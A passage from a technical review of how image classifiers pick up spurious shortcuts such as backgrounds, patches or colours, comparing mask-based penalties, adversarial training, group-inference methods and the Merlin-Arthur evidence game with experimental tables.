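| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The new penalty did best, but discarding the images with patches achieved more than half of its gain in F1. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and kept them from searching more widely for good settings. The experiment also leaves out the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion beside a patch, because the dataset contains no such image.

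*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that contextual decomposition needs custom rules for each type of layer, which may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks.

### Shortcuts that a mask cannot cover

A patch occupies its own pixels, so a mask can cover it without hiding the lesion. Colour is harder to separate. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both reached only 0.2% test accuracy. Penalizing the importance of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, raised it to 31.0%. On their version of Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut stays in the corners, every penalty they tried reached at least 97%.

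*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) built a benchmark around this difficulty called CLEVR-Hans, which Turan and colleagues later used for their Neural Concept Verifier. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The images are computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In the three-class version, images in the first class always contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training the cube is always grey. Images in the second class always contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and in training the sphere is always metal. The third class has no such shortcut. The test images vary the large cube's colour and the small sphere's material.

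Marking the relevant objects does little here, because the cube is relevant but shares its pixels with its grey colour, which isn't. Stammer and colleagues therefore built a model in two parts. One part turns the image into a table of objects with their shape, size, colour and material, and the other classifies the scene from the table. The explanation then shows which entries mattered, and a person can correct it entry by entry.

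| Model | Feedback | Test accuracy, three classes (%) | Test accuracy, seven classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | Masks of the relevant objects | 70.3 → 70.8 | 84.5 → 89.3 |
| Model with an object table | Correct entries in the table | 81.7 → 91.3 | 91.0 → 95.0 |

All of these models scored at least 96% on validation images that shared the shortcuts. Feedback on concepts clearly worked better than masks on the three-class version, but Stammer and colleagues simulated the person giving the feedback and gave the model the true rule for every class. Anyone who can state those rules could apply them to the object table without training a classifier on it.

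Stammer and colleagues ran a fairer test of the idea, using the single instruction that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have dropped from about 96% to 83%. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of this side effect is uncertain. The object table also has to include the shortcut. A person could reject "grey" only because the first part of the model was trained on scenes with labelled objects, and colour was one of the labels.

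### Giving the mask to an adversary

An input gradient describes the model only very close to a training example. In the two-feature example this is enough, because the weights are the same everywhere. But a neural network can be insensitive to the background at every training photo and still respond to it elsewhere. Heo and colleagues showed this with points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was irrelevant. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was vertical near the training points but curved between them. It became straight only when they also strongly penalized large weights, and such a strong penalty can prevent the network from learning the relevant features well.

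Their alternative gives the mask to an opponent. For an image $x$ with mask $m$, the opponent may change each marked pixel by up to $\rho$ and leaves the others alone. Training minimizes

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \mu \max_{|u_d|\le\rho} \ell\big(f(x+m\odot u),\,y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $u$ the change, $\mu$ a weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the change pixel by pixel. This is perturbation-based adversarial training restricted to the region a person has marked. Unlike Morgana, the opponent alters the input, so it can create evidence that the data lack. With $\rho = 2$, it can turn grass ($+1$) into sand ($-1$) under a cow. For the model with weights 1 and 3, the loss then jumps from 0.018 to 2.13, while the model that uses only shape is unaffected. With $\rho = 0.5$, the first model's loss reaches only 0.08, so a weak opponent exerts little pressure.

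Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a large network. Heo and colleagues either approximate it with a gradient search or compute an upper limit on the loss by passing ranges of pixel values through the network, which is practical only for small networks. They tested both methods, alone and together with the gradient penalty, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

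| Method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Random changes to marked pixels | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Opponent with gradient search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Gradient search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
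| Ranges and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

The opponent beat both plain penalties on all three datasets. Group DRO received less information, as Heo and colleagues acknowledge, because it had group labels but no masks. The plant result also needs some caution because the networks had relied on the background behind the leaves, and the test images replaced it with a uniform colour. Any method that draws attention away from the background should therefore do well.

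On the decoy digits, the combination did far better than either part. In this version, the decoy fills half the image, and each of its pixels reveals the digit. Heo and colleagues calculated how having many irrelevant features weakens training with random changes. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features each equal the label, while the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. A linear model trained with random changes gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$. For $K=10$, that is 91% with one irrelevant feature and 1% with 990. The gradient penalty avoids this problem, but it also made the network less sensitive to the digit itself.

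Regularization lowered accuracy on cancerous skin images, which worst-group accuracy does not show. Ordinary training classified 79.6% of these images correctly, compared with 63.2% for the gradient penalty, 62.2% for contextual decomposition, and 70.4% for the gradient search and gradient penalty together. Accuracy on benign lesions without patches rose in all three cases. The networks had evidently become more likely to classify any lesion without a patch as benign, even when it was cancerous. Heo and colleagues used a small network without pretraining, which may partly explain why contextual decomposition looks worse here than in the experiment by Rieger and colleagues.

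Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, put the opponent inside the penalty. It searches the marked region for the change that makes the model most sensitive to the marked pixels:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert u\rVert<\rho} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x+m\odot u)\big\rVert .$$

If this gradient stays small throughout the region, the model's output can't change much there, so the penalty applies beyond the training example itself. Ghitu and colleagues report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods and an average gain of 6 percentage points in accuracy. Masks on 20% of the training examples were enough, and the quality of the masks mattered more than their number.

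### Better heatmaps without better predictions

These methods are based on the assumption that a model with the right explanation will also generalize better. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from the same assumption but came to doubt it. In one task, networks had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. A second task had the same design, but the disease was pneumonia and the direction from which the X-ray was taken replaced the source.

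They compared the gradient penalty with three other methods that use masks. GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalizes any resulting change in the network's internal representation. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled images. Overlap is the area shared by the heatmap and the mask, divided by the total area the two cover.

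| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Training on shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

An AUC of 0.20 is far below chance because the correlation was reversed in the test. ActDiff removed much of the reliance on this correlation in the pneumonia task, yet its heatmaps agreed even less with the marked regions. On the heart task, the method with the best AUC had only slightly better overlap than ordinary training. In a synthetic dataset where the shortcut was a shape in one corner, better heatmaps did accompany better predictions.

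The difference probably arises because the direction of an X-ray affects the whole picture, including the lungs. The shortcut would then lie inside the mask as well as outside it, and penalizing the outside could not remove it. Viviano and colleagues mention this possibility and add that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test data were large. The pneumonia overlaps are also so low for every method that differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence. Still, the results are a strong reason not to accept a corrected heatmap as proof of a corrected model. Penalties can also do harm when there is no shortcut to remove. On versions of the data without the correlation, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

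### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

To create a mask, someone must already suspect the feature. The study of dog-breed classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that explanations often don't raise that suspicion, though supporters might argue that they can. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5, participants' median willingness to recommend a model that relied on a spurious signal was 4 without explanations. Among unwarned participants, every kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, which indicates hesitation rather than rejection. Among warned participants, only scores for named concepts helped, lowering it to 2.

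Part of the difficulty is that heatmaps can highlight only what is in the image. When Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays of hands, its heatmaps for X-rays without the tag gave no clear warning. Reliance on a blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of some explanation methods and proposes a way to compare how well they detect unknown correlations.

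Looking for patterns across a whole dataset may help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to a model, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. This method needs no list of concepts, though it probably suits a tag in a fixed corner better than a colour that can appear anywhere. If Delzer and Bender's heatmap clusters are good enough, they can also supply the labels for correction methods such as group DRO, which takes less work than marking every image.

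Ross and colleagues had already proposed a method that needs no masks. They train a model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train another model, and repeat. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the accuracy achieved on the unaltered digits, but some later models used the grey squares again. The procedure marks whatever the previous model used, so it would discard good features as well as bad ones.

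Newer methods that generate their own masks have a similar problem. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) warns that ready-made segmentation programs can highlight irrelevant regions, and trains a mask generator together with the classifier instead. If grass predicts "cow" in every training photo, such a generator could well mark the grass as relevant.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses explanations to alter the training images. For a photo of a goose, the program finds regions whose removal pushes the model towards a similar class, such as "coot". It replaces them with a mixture of blurred and averaged content and trains the model to still answer "goose". With a network pretrained on images and captions, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 31.6% to 49.7% on drawings and other artistic versions of the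 same kinds of objects. Most of the gain on the artistic images came from the way the program filled the regions. With the same search but without this filling, accuracy on those images was 34.8%.

Chen and colleagues didn't test the method on a planted shortcut, and it isn't clear that the method would remove one. If a model recognizes cows by their shape, the program blurs the cow and may teach the model to use the grass. The program also keeps an altered image only if the model still classifies it correctly. A model that relies entirely on grass would probably fail once the grass is blurred, and the program would discard the image that could have corrected the model.

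## Can an opponent reveal a feature that never errs in the training data?

Suppose someone deletes the 20 exceptional photos, so that all 990 remaining cows stand on grass and all 990 remaining camels stand on sand. Grass now predicts "cow" without error. Group DRO has no examples from the two groups it should protect, and if the first model in Just Train Twice follows the background rule, it makes no mistakes for the second model to learn from. A person who suspects the background can still mark it as irrelevant. But as long as the game treats the animal and the background alike, Morgana, the adversarial evidence supplier, can't expose the grass to someone who doesn't already suspect it.

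### Why the game can't tell the animal from the background

Think of each photo as having two parts, an animal and a background. The argument needs four premises:

- In the training photos, the animal and the background always agree.
- Merlin and Morgana can only select parts of a photo. They can't alter a part or combine parts of different photos.
- The limits on selection are the same for both parts. If Merlin may send the cow, he may also send the grass.
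- The players' scores depend only on Arthur's answer and the photo's label.

Let $\tau$ be the operation that exchanges "cow" with "grass" and "camel" with "sand". Every cow photo contains both a cow and grass, and every camel photo both a camel and sand, so $\tau$ turns each photo's set of parts into itself. Now take any Merlin $M$, Morgana $\widehat{M}$ and Arthur $A$, and construct three mirrored players:

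$$M'(x)=\tau(M(x)),\qquad \widehat{M}'(x)=\tau(\widehat{M}(x)),\qquad A'(z)=A(\tau(z)) .$$

If Merlin used to send animals, his mirror image sends backgrounds. Applying $\tau$ twice changes nothing, so

$$A'(M'(x)) = A(\tau(\tau(M(x)))) = A(M(x)) ,$$

and the same holds for Morgana. The mirrored Arthur gives the same answer on every photo as the original. Completeness, soundness and the losses are therefore identical, and no amount of optimizing them gives a reason to prefer the animal.

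Wäldchen and colleagues define a feature selector as a function that always chooses something present in the input, so from a cow photo Morgana can send the cow, the grass, both or neither. An Arthur who relies on the background answers "cow" when he sees grass and "don't know" when he sees only an animal. He would answer "camel" only if he saw sand, which no cow photo contains, so Morgana cannot make him misclassify a cow photo.

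| What Arthur accepts as evidence | Completeness | Soundness | His answer for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | 100% | 100% | cow |
| The background | 100% | 100% | camel |
| Either part | 100% | 100% | depends on which part he is shown |
| Only both parts together, if they agree | 100% | 100% | don't know |

This doesn't contradict the theorems of Wäldchen and colleagues. When there are no errors, their first theorem guarantees that Merlin's features have a precision of 1 on the whole dataset, and grass has that precision. The guarantee concerns information about the class within the data's distribution, and a cow on a beach lies outside that distribution.

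Giving Morgana more power wouldn't by itself show which rule is right. If she could paste a cow onto sand, she could create a photo on which the animal rule and the background rule disagree. But someone would then have to say whether the right answer is "cow" or "camel", because the training data doesn't determine it.

### What a few exceptions change

With the 20 exceptional photos back in the data, the symmetry is no longer exact, but the background still has 99% completeness, soundness and precision, as calculated earlier. An Arthur who recognized every animal would score 100% on all three, one percentage point higher.

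That advantage disappears if shapes are harder to read than colours. Suppose Arthur mistakes 3% of the animals in each class for the other kind. Merlin's evidence then fails on 3% of the photos, and Morgana can send the same misread shapes to get a wrong answer. Completeness and soundness are both 97%, lower than for the background. With $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $B$ equal to 1, the second theorem guarantees an average precision of 0.94 for the shapes and 0.98 for the background. An auditor who compared only these figures would approve the model that relies on the background and reject the better one.

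Morgana can do more against features that match a class by coincidence. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a two-valued feature unrelated to the class. The probability that it takes the same value in all $n$ examples of a rare class is $2^{1-n}$, or 1 in 512 for ten examples. Among 1,000 independent features like this, about two would match all ten examples. But about half of the examples in the common class also have the value shared by the rare class, and Morgana can select it from them. If camels never stand on grass, she has no such examples for grass.

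### Separating the two parts by cropping

In the blog post about Deiseroth and colleagues' method, Parcalabescu argues that an adversary can separate cows from grass even when no photo shows one without the other. Merlin and Morgana may select part of an input, so they can attach a label to that part alone. According to the post, the crops can therefore support two claims that whole photos can't: that the animal is sufficient evidence and that the background isn't.

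Cropping creates inputs on which the rules differ. An Arthur who follows the animal rule answers "cow" when shown only a cow, while one who follows the background rule answers "don't know". But cropping doesn't determine which answer is right. The two claims turn out as the post describes only if Merlin sends the animal and Morgana sends the background, and nothing in the method assigns these roles. Merlin hides the parts that Arthur relies on least and Morgana hides those he relies on most, so what Arthur learns depends on what he relies on at that moment.

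A learner may well rely on a spurious feature such as grass. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a network's predictions for landbirds on land in the Waterbirds data and found that it learned the background, which is the spurious feature, much faster than the birds themselves. The paper also proves that, in a simplified model of training, the spurious feature is learned faster early on if it is frequent and strong enough.

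In the two-feature model from the previous section, suppose Arthur gives the animal's shape a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 3, and hiding a part removes its contribution to the score.

| What Arthur sees of a cow photo | Score | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow and grass | 4 | 98% |
| Grass only | 3 | 95% |
| Cow only | 1 | 73% |

Hiding the grass lowers the probability far more than hiding the cow does, so the grass ranks as the more important part. Merlin therefore shows Arthur only the grass, and Morgana shows him only the cow. The post's version of the training teaches Arthur to answer on Merlin's evidence and abstain on Morgana's, so he learns to answer "cow" when he sees grass alone and "don't know" when he sees a cow alone, which is the reverse of the intended lesson. The procedure reinforces whichever feature Arthur already relies on more, so it would have taught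 him the right lesson if he had started with a weight of 3 on the shape and 1 on the background.

How harmful this is depends on the scoring of Morgana's evidence, which differs between versions of the game.

| Version | Target for grass alone, sent by Merlin | Target for a cow alone, sent by Morgana |
|---|---|---|
| Image game of Wäldchen and colleagues | cow | "cow" or "don't know", in any proportion |
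| January 2026 paper on retrieved documents | cow | an equal split between "cow" and "don't know" |
| Blog post | cow | don't know |

In the image game, Arthur loses nothing by also recognizing the cow, but he has no reason to stop using the grass. The equal split in the paper by Deiseroth and colleagues pulls his answer for a cow alone towards 50%. The strict rule in the post is the most harmful here because it penalizes Arthur for recognizing the cow.

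One could instead design a Morgana who tries to get any answer at all under the strict rule. She would send grass to an Arthur who relies on grass, and he would learn to distrust it. But once Merlin switched to the cow, Morgana could send the cow too, because both can send any part of the photo. Arthur would eventually receive the same piece with two conflicting targets.

The results on retrieved documents don't show that cropping avoids this problem. In a HotpotQA example from Deiseroth and colleagues, two sentences supported the answer. AtMan highlighted neither before training, one after standard fine-tuning, and both after Merlin-Arthur training. So the game can apparently move a model towards evidence it had not been using. But in a question-answering dataset, different questions depend on different sentences, and a misleading cue is unlikely to accompany the right answer every time.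 The exceptions can reveal that the cue is misleading, as cows on sand do in the photo example.

### What could break the tie

The best reply to the symmetry argument is that real players rarely treat the two parts alike. Arthur may have seen cows in barns and on roads during pretraining, and so respond more readily to the animal. A procedure that reinforces his existing preference would then reinforce the right one. Language models start with an even greater advantage because they were trained on many texts in which a deadline, not the rule about signed letters, decides whether a notice is late.

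Pretraining makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their pretrained Waterbirds network could recognize the birds almost as well as one trained without misleading backgrounds, yet it still gave the background too much weight. Similarly, a network that can recognize a cow may still rely more on the background.

Limits on the size of the evidence can also break the tie. Wäldchen and colleagues' theory can restrict features to a certain size or to connected regions. Suppose Arthur needs 500 pixels to recognize a cow and 50 to recognize grass. If Merlin may send at most 100 pixels, he can send enough for Arthur to recognize the grass but not the cow, so the limit favours the shortcut. If instead a small lesion determines the diagnosis and the spurious feature is a faint tint that Arthur can detect only over most of the picture, the same limit excludes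 the shortcut. Someone has to know roughly how large the two features are to tell which case applies.

In both cases, the preference for the proper feature comes from the pretraining data or from whoever sets the limit. The adversary, Morgana, does not identify that feature but may still help by preventing Merlin and Arthur from using a private code.

### Inferring groups from the same data

Methods that infer groups face a similar obstacle. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) study data pooled from several environments, such as different places or years, without a record of which example came from which. They prove that inputs and labels alone are not enough to find the features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments.

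The example has two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label under two processes, with equal amounts of data from each environment.

| Process | $X_1$ in the two environments | $X_2$ in the two environments | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% | $X_1$ |
| B | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% | $X_2$ |

Under either process, $X_1$ agrees with the label in 75% of the pooled data and $X_2$ in 85%, and the frequencies of all combinations are identical. A program that sees only the pooled data must therefore give the same answer for both processes, and that answer is wrong for at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that such a rival process exists for the pooled data of any process of this kind. Unlike the symmetry argument, their result doesn't require a feature that never errs. Both features have many exceptions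 here, but the data doesn't show which are noise in the label and which are failures of a shortcut.

One experiment tested this with coloured digits. Colour predicted the label better than shape in both training sets, but shape was the stable feature in one and colour in the other. The unstable feature agreed with the label on only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy when shape is stable (%) | Test accuracy when colour is stable (%) |
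|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Extra weight on a simple network's mistakes | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Environment inference, the method of Creager and colleagues, assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature. The first model relied on colour in both tests, so the method succeeded when colour was the shortcut and failed when colour was the stable feature. Invariant risk minimization, which searches for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment, did well in both tests because its training data included the environment of each example.

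Lin and colleagues propose recording additional information $Z$, such as the time or place of a photo, and dividing the data into environments on that basis. Their method trains an opponent to find the division $\rho(Z)$ that makes the classifier's features look least stable. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, $X_v$ for the stable features and $X_s$ for a spurious one. The method needs two conditions:

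$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every division } \rho ,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some division } \rho .$$

Under the first condition, the time or place adds no information about the label once the stable features are known. Under the second, at least one division reveals a change in how the spurious feature relates to the label. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for their method to select exactly the stable features. The conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, the method ranks some other set of features above the stable ones, and if the second fails, it ranks a set that includes a spurious feature above them.

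An opponent can't avoid this result by dividing the data according to inputs and labels, or by freely assigning each example to a group, as environment inference does. The division could then encode the label itself, which violates the first condition.

Suitable extra information helps when the correlation varies. In an experiment on recognizing smiles in celebrity faces, gender was the spurious feature. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. The new method also reached 47.6% with one extra attribute, but 67.3% with seven, including "young" and "eyeglasses". Invariant risk minimization reached 75.0% with environments based on gender.

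A feature that never errs fails the second condition no matter what anyone records. If grass always means "cow", then $H(Y \mid \text{grass or sand})$ is zero, and dividing the data by farm, season or camera can't reduce it further. Even a complete record of the true environments wouldn't help, because the background would look stable across all of them.

In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, performance declined as the data approached this limit. A stable feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the spurious feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the data and less often in the second.

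| Agreement of the spurious feature in the second half | New method, worst test environment (%) | Invariant risk minimization with the true halves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| 80% | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| 90% | 75.9 | 76.5 |

The new method gave nearly all the benefit of the true division, but that benefit shrank as the spurious correlation became more uniform.

### A test with concepts instead of pixels

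Turan and colleagues' Neural Concept Verifier allows a more direct test of Merlin and Morgana on shortcuts in the dataset. They used CLEVR-Hans, a benchmark by Stammer and colleagues in which, for example, the large cube that helps define one class is always grey during training. A crop that shows the cube also shows its colour, so cropping pixels couldn't test the cube's size and shape separately from its colour, even if the suppliers knew what to look for.

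Turan and colleagues therefore let the suppliers select concepts. A program pretrained on CLEVR, the collection of scenes the benchmark is based on, turns each image into 64 entries describing its objects, and its weights stay fixed. Merlin and Morgana each select 12 entries, and Arthur either classifies the scene from those entries alone or abstains. All three are neural networks that can process the objects in any order. After training, only Merlin and Arthur are used.

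Merlin's loss is the same as in the original image game. For Morgana's evidence, the target is the correct class or "don't know", whichever Arthur already gives the higher probability. Arthur minimizes the average of the two losses. Gradient descent can't smoothly adjust a yes-or-no choice of exactly 12 entries, so the suppliers learn with continuous weights on all the entries. Arthur then trains on the 12 entries with the largest weights.

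The table includes two models that use all the concepts without Merlin or Morgana. One combines the concepts linearly and the other with a nonlinear network. "Clean" is the share of training and validation images without the shortcut. Each cell gives the accuracy on validation images with the shortcut, the accuracy on test images without it, and the difference between them. The figures are averages over 20 training runs.

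| Clean | Model | CLEVR-Hans3 (%) | CLEVR-Hans7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Linear | 95.65 / 90.54 / 5.11 | 90.37 / 85.27 / 5.10 |
| 0% | Nonlinear | 98.70 / 95.04 / 3.66 | 98.09 / 90.69 / 7.40 |
| 0% | Neural Concept Verifier | 99.44 / 94.21 / 5.23 | 98.38 / 92.23 / 6.15 |
| 1% | Linear | 96.28 / 91.03 / 5.25 | 90.74 / 85.41 / 5.33 |
| 1% | Nonlinear | 99.10 / 94.84 / 4.26 | 98.17 / 92.65 / 5.52 |
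| 1% | Neural Concept Verifier | 99.37 / 97.11 / 2.26 | 98.19 / 94.68 / 3.51 |
| 5% | Linear | 95.38 / 93.34 / 2.04 | 90.37 / 86.37 / 4.00 |
| 5% | Nonlinear | 98.41 / 96.13 / 2.28 | 98.32 / 95.19 / 3.13 |
| 5% | Neural Concept Verifier | 99.59 / 98.88 / 0.71 | 98.47 / 96.24 / 2.23 |
| 20% | Linear | 95.67 / 93.46 / 2.21 | 89.93 / 87.21 / 2.72 |
| 20% | Nonlinear | 99.15 / 98.09 / 1.06 | 98.21 / 97.00 / 1.21 |
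| 20% | Neural Concept Verifier | 99.37 / 98.82 / 0.55 | 98.63 / 97.74 / 0.89 |

On CLEVR-Hans3 without clean data, the Neural Concept Verifier reached 94.21% test accuracy and the nonlinear model 95.04%. This contradicts Turan and colleagues' statement that their method has the highest accuracy in every setting, even without clean data. The gap between the two models is only about twice its standard error, so the game may have made no difference there. With 1% clean data, or 105 images, the Neural Concept Verifier rose to 97.11%, clearly ahead of the nonlinear model, which stayed at 94.84%.

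The nonlinear model appears to be Arthur before the game begins. Turan and colleagues first train Arthur on all the concepts without the suppliers, and its test accuracies at that stage match the nonlinear model's to two decimal places on the versions without shortcuts. If they are the same model, the table shows the effect of the game. Without clean data, the game changed test accuracy by −0.83 points on the three-class version and +1.54 on the seven-class version. With 1% clean data, it added 2.27 and 2.03 points, respectively.

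This pattern fits the symmetry argument reasonably well. Without exceptions, the game's effect has no consistent direction, and with a few exceptions, it helps on both versions. On CLEVR-Hans3 without clean data, the game raised accuracy on images with the shortcut and lowered it on those without. Reinforcing an existing shortcut would have this effect, though the changes are small. The gain on CLEVR-Hans7 at 0% needs another explanation, such as the limit of 12 concepts or the additional training. The tie may not be exact in these scenes either, since grey objects can presumably appear in other classes.

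Most of the resistance to the shortcut seems to come from the pretrained concepts. The ordinary image network that Stammer and colleagues trained scored 70.3% on the three-class test, and their model with an object table scored 81.7% before any human feedback. The nonlinear model here scored 95.04% without an adversary or any clean images. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the reply to the symmetry argument relies on this kind of help from prior knowledge.

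Morgana's contribution is less clear. Turan and colleagues didn't repeat the shortcut experiments without her, so the gains could come partly from Merlin's selection. They varied the number of selected concepts from 4 to 12 only on data without shortcuts, so we don't know whether a tighter limit would favour the rule or the shortcut. They also give no soundness figures for the versions with shortcuts, although by the symmetry argument a perfect score there would not rule out reliance on grey. They state that the method gives no causal guarantee.

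A person inspecting Merlin's concepts could miss the shortcut too. In one example, Turan and colleagues say that the selected concepts recover the class rule, which they describe as a small cube and a small metal sphere. The benchmark's actual rule requires the cube to be metal, and the sphere's metal is the shortcut. This may just be loose wording, but it shows how easily a feature that always accompanies a class can be mistaken for part of its definition.

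The comparison includes no group robustness method or explanation-based regularization, though both could have used the same information. For example, the 105 clean images could have gone into a small balanced set for retraining the last layer, and a penalty on the colour entries would have needed no clean images. The table shows that the game makes good use of a few exceptions, but not whether it uses them better than reweighting would.

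## Does exposure come before the model relies on the feature?

Exposing a feature "before a model relies on it" could mean exposing it before deployment, when the model may have a shortcut but nobody is using the model yet. It could also mean before the reliance has settled, while training is still changing how much the feature counts, or before any reliance exists, when there is only a correlation in the data. An adversary that attacks a model can expose a feature before deployment, or before the reliance settles if it joins training early enough. It can't expose a feature before any reliance exists, because it would have nothing to exploit.

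### Exploitation needs reliance

Morgana's loss equals $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability Arthur gives to wrong classes, and she selects the evidence that makes it as large as possible. If Arthur ignores a feature $g$, then adding it to any other evidence $z$ leaves his answer unchanged:

$$A(z \cup g) = A(z) .$$

Morgana therefore gains nothing by sending such a feature. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Wäldchen and colleagues also penalized both suppliers for the size of their selections, which gives her a reason to leave it out.

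Take one of the ten photos of a camel on grass, at two points in Arthur's training. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Point in training | Morgana sends | "Don't know" | "Cow" | "Camel" | Loss she maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | grass | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.41 |
| Early | sky | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.41 |
| Later | grass | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.61 |
| Later | sky | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.41 |

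Morgana prefers grass only once Arthur treats it as a sign of a cow. Before that, she might send grass by chance, but she would send sky just as often, so someone watching her selections would see no pattern.

In principle the delay could be very short, because a search procedure that always sends the best piece would switch to grass as soon as grass had the slightest advantage. But an untrained network has random weights, so many irrelevant pieces also have slight advantages, and grass would not stand out among them.

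Morgana can expose a spurious feature earlier than methods that rely on mistakes on whole photos. In the two-feature model used earlier, suppose Arthur gives shape a weight of 3 and background a weight of 1. A camel on grass then scores $-3+1=-2$, which means a 12% probability of "cow". Arthur classifies the whole photo correctly, so Just Train Twice would have no mistake to learn from. But grass alone scores 1, which means a 73% probability of "cow", so Morgana can already exploit it.

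Published experiments have mostly introduced Morgana late. On the census data, Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then with both suppliers for 20. On the digits, they measured soundness only after 12 rounds of the game. They also found that a neural network playing Morgana diverges when Arthur can't be fooled, and needs time to recover if Arthur becomes vulnerable again. A search procedure finds the new weakness at once. The attack success rates on beer reviews show that a predictor relied on certain words, but not when it began to.

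### Which feature a network learns first

How long an opponent has to intervene depends on how quickly the model comes to rely on the spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar give the most precise answer, though for a small network and artificial data. In their data, two of an input's $d$ values jointly determine the label. The spurious feature is a third value, $x_3$, which disagrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

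In a very brief opening phase, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the sign that makes it useful for predicting the label. In a second phase, these weights grow exponentially. The weights on the real feature can also grow exponentially, but they start smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. By the end of the second phase, the network's answer on a typical input already depends entirely on $x_3$.

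Most of training is still to come. In the remaining phase, a neuron's weight $w$ on the shortcut changes at each step by an amount roughly proportional to

$$\eta\, w\,\big(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\psi(\bar\gamma)$ is the network's average confidence in the shortcut's answer. With 1% exceptions, the weight would stop growing at a confidence of 99%, when the network trusts the shortcut exactly as much as the data warrants. Meanwhile, the shortcut suppresses the real feature.

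The proof that the shortcut comes first, unlike the proof of lasting suppression, also holds for a fixed share of exceptions. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a single idealized neuron whose weight on the shortcut has settled. The weight on the real feature then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} .$$

If the weight on the real feature starts at 0.01, it takes almost five times as long to overtake the weight on the shortcut when 1% of examples are exceptions to the shortcut as when 10% are. In simulations with enough exceptions, several neurons learned the real feature around step 500, while others kept the shortcut.

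The shortcut can therefore be caught before it settles, but in this model only during a small part of training. Acting too early may also fail. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that if Just Train Twice stops its first model before the exponential growth ends, that model's mistakes may not match the exceptions.

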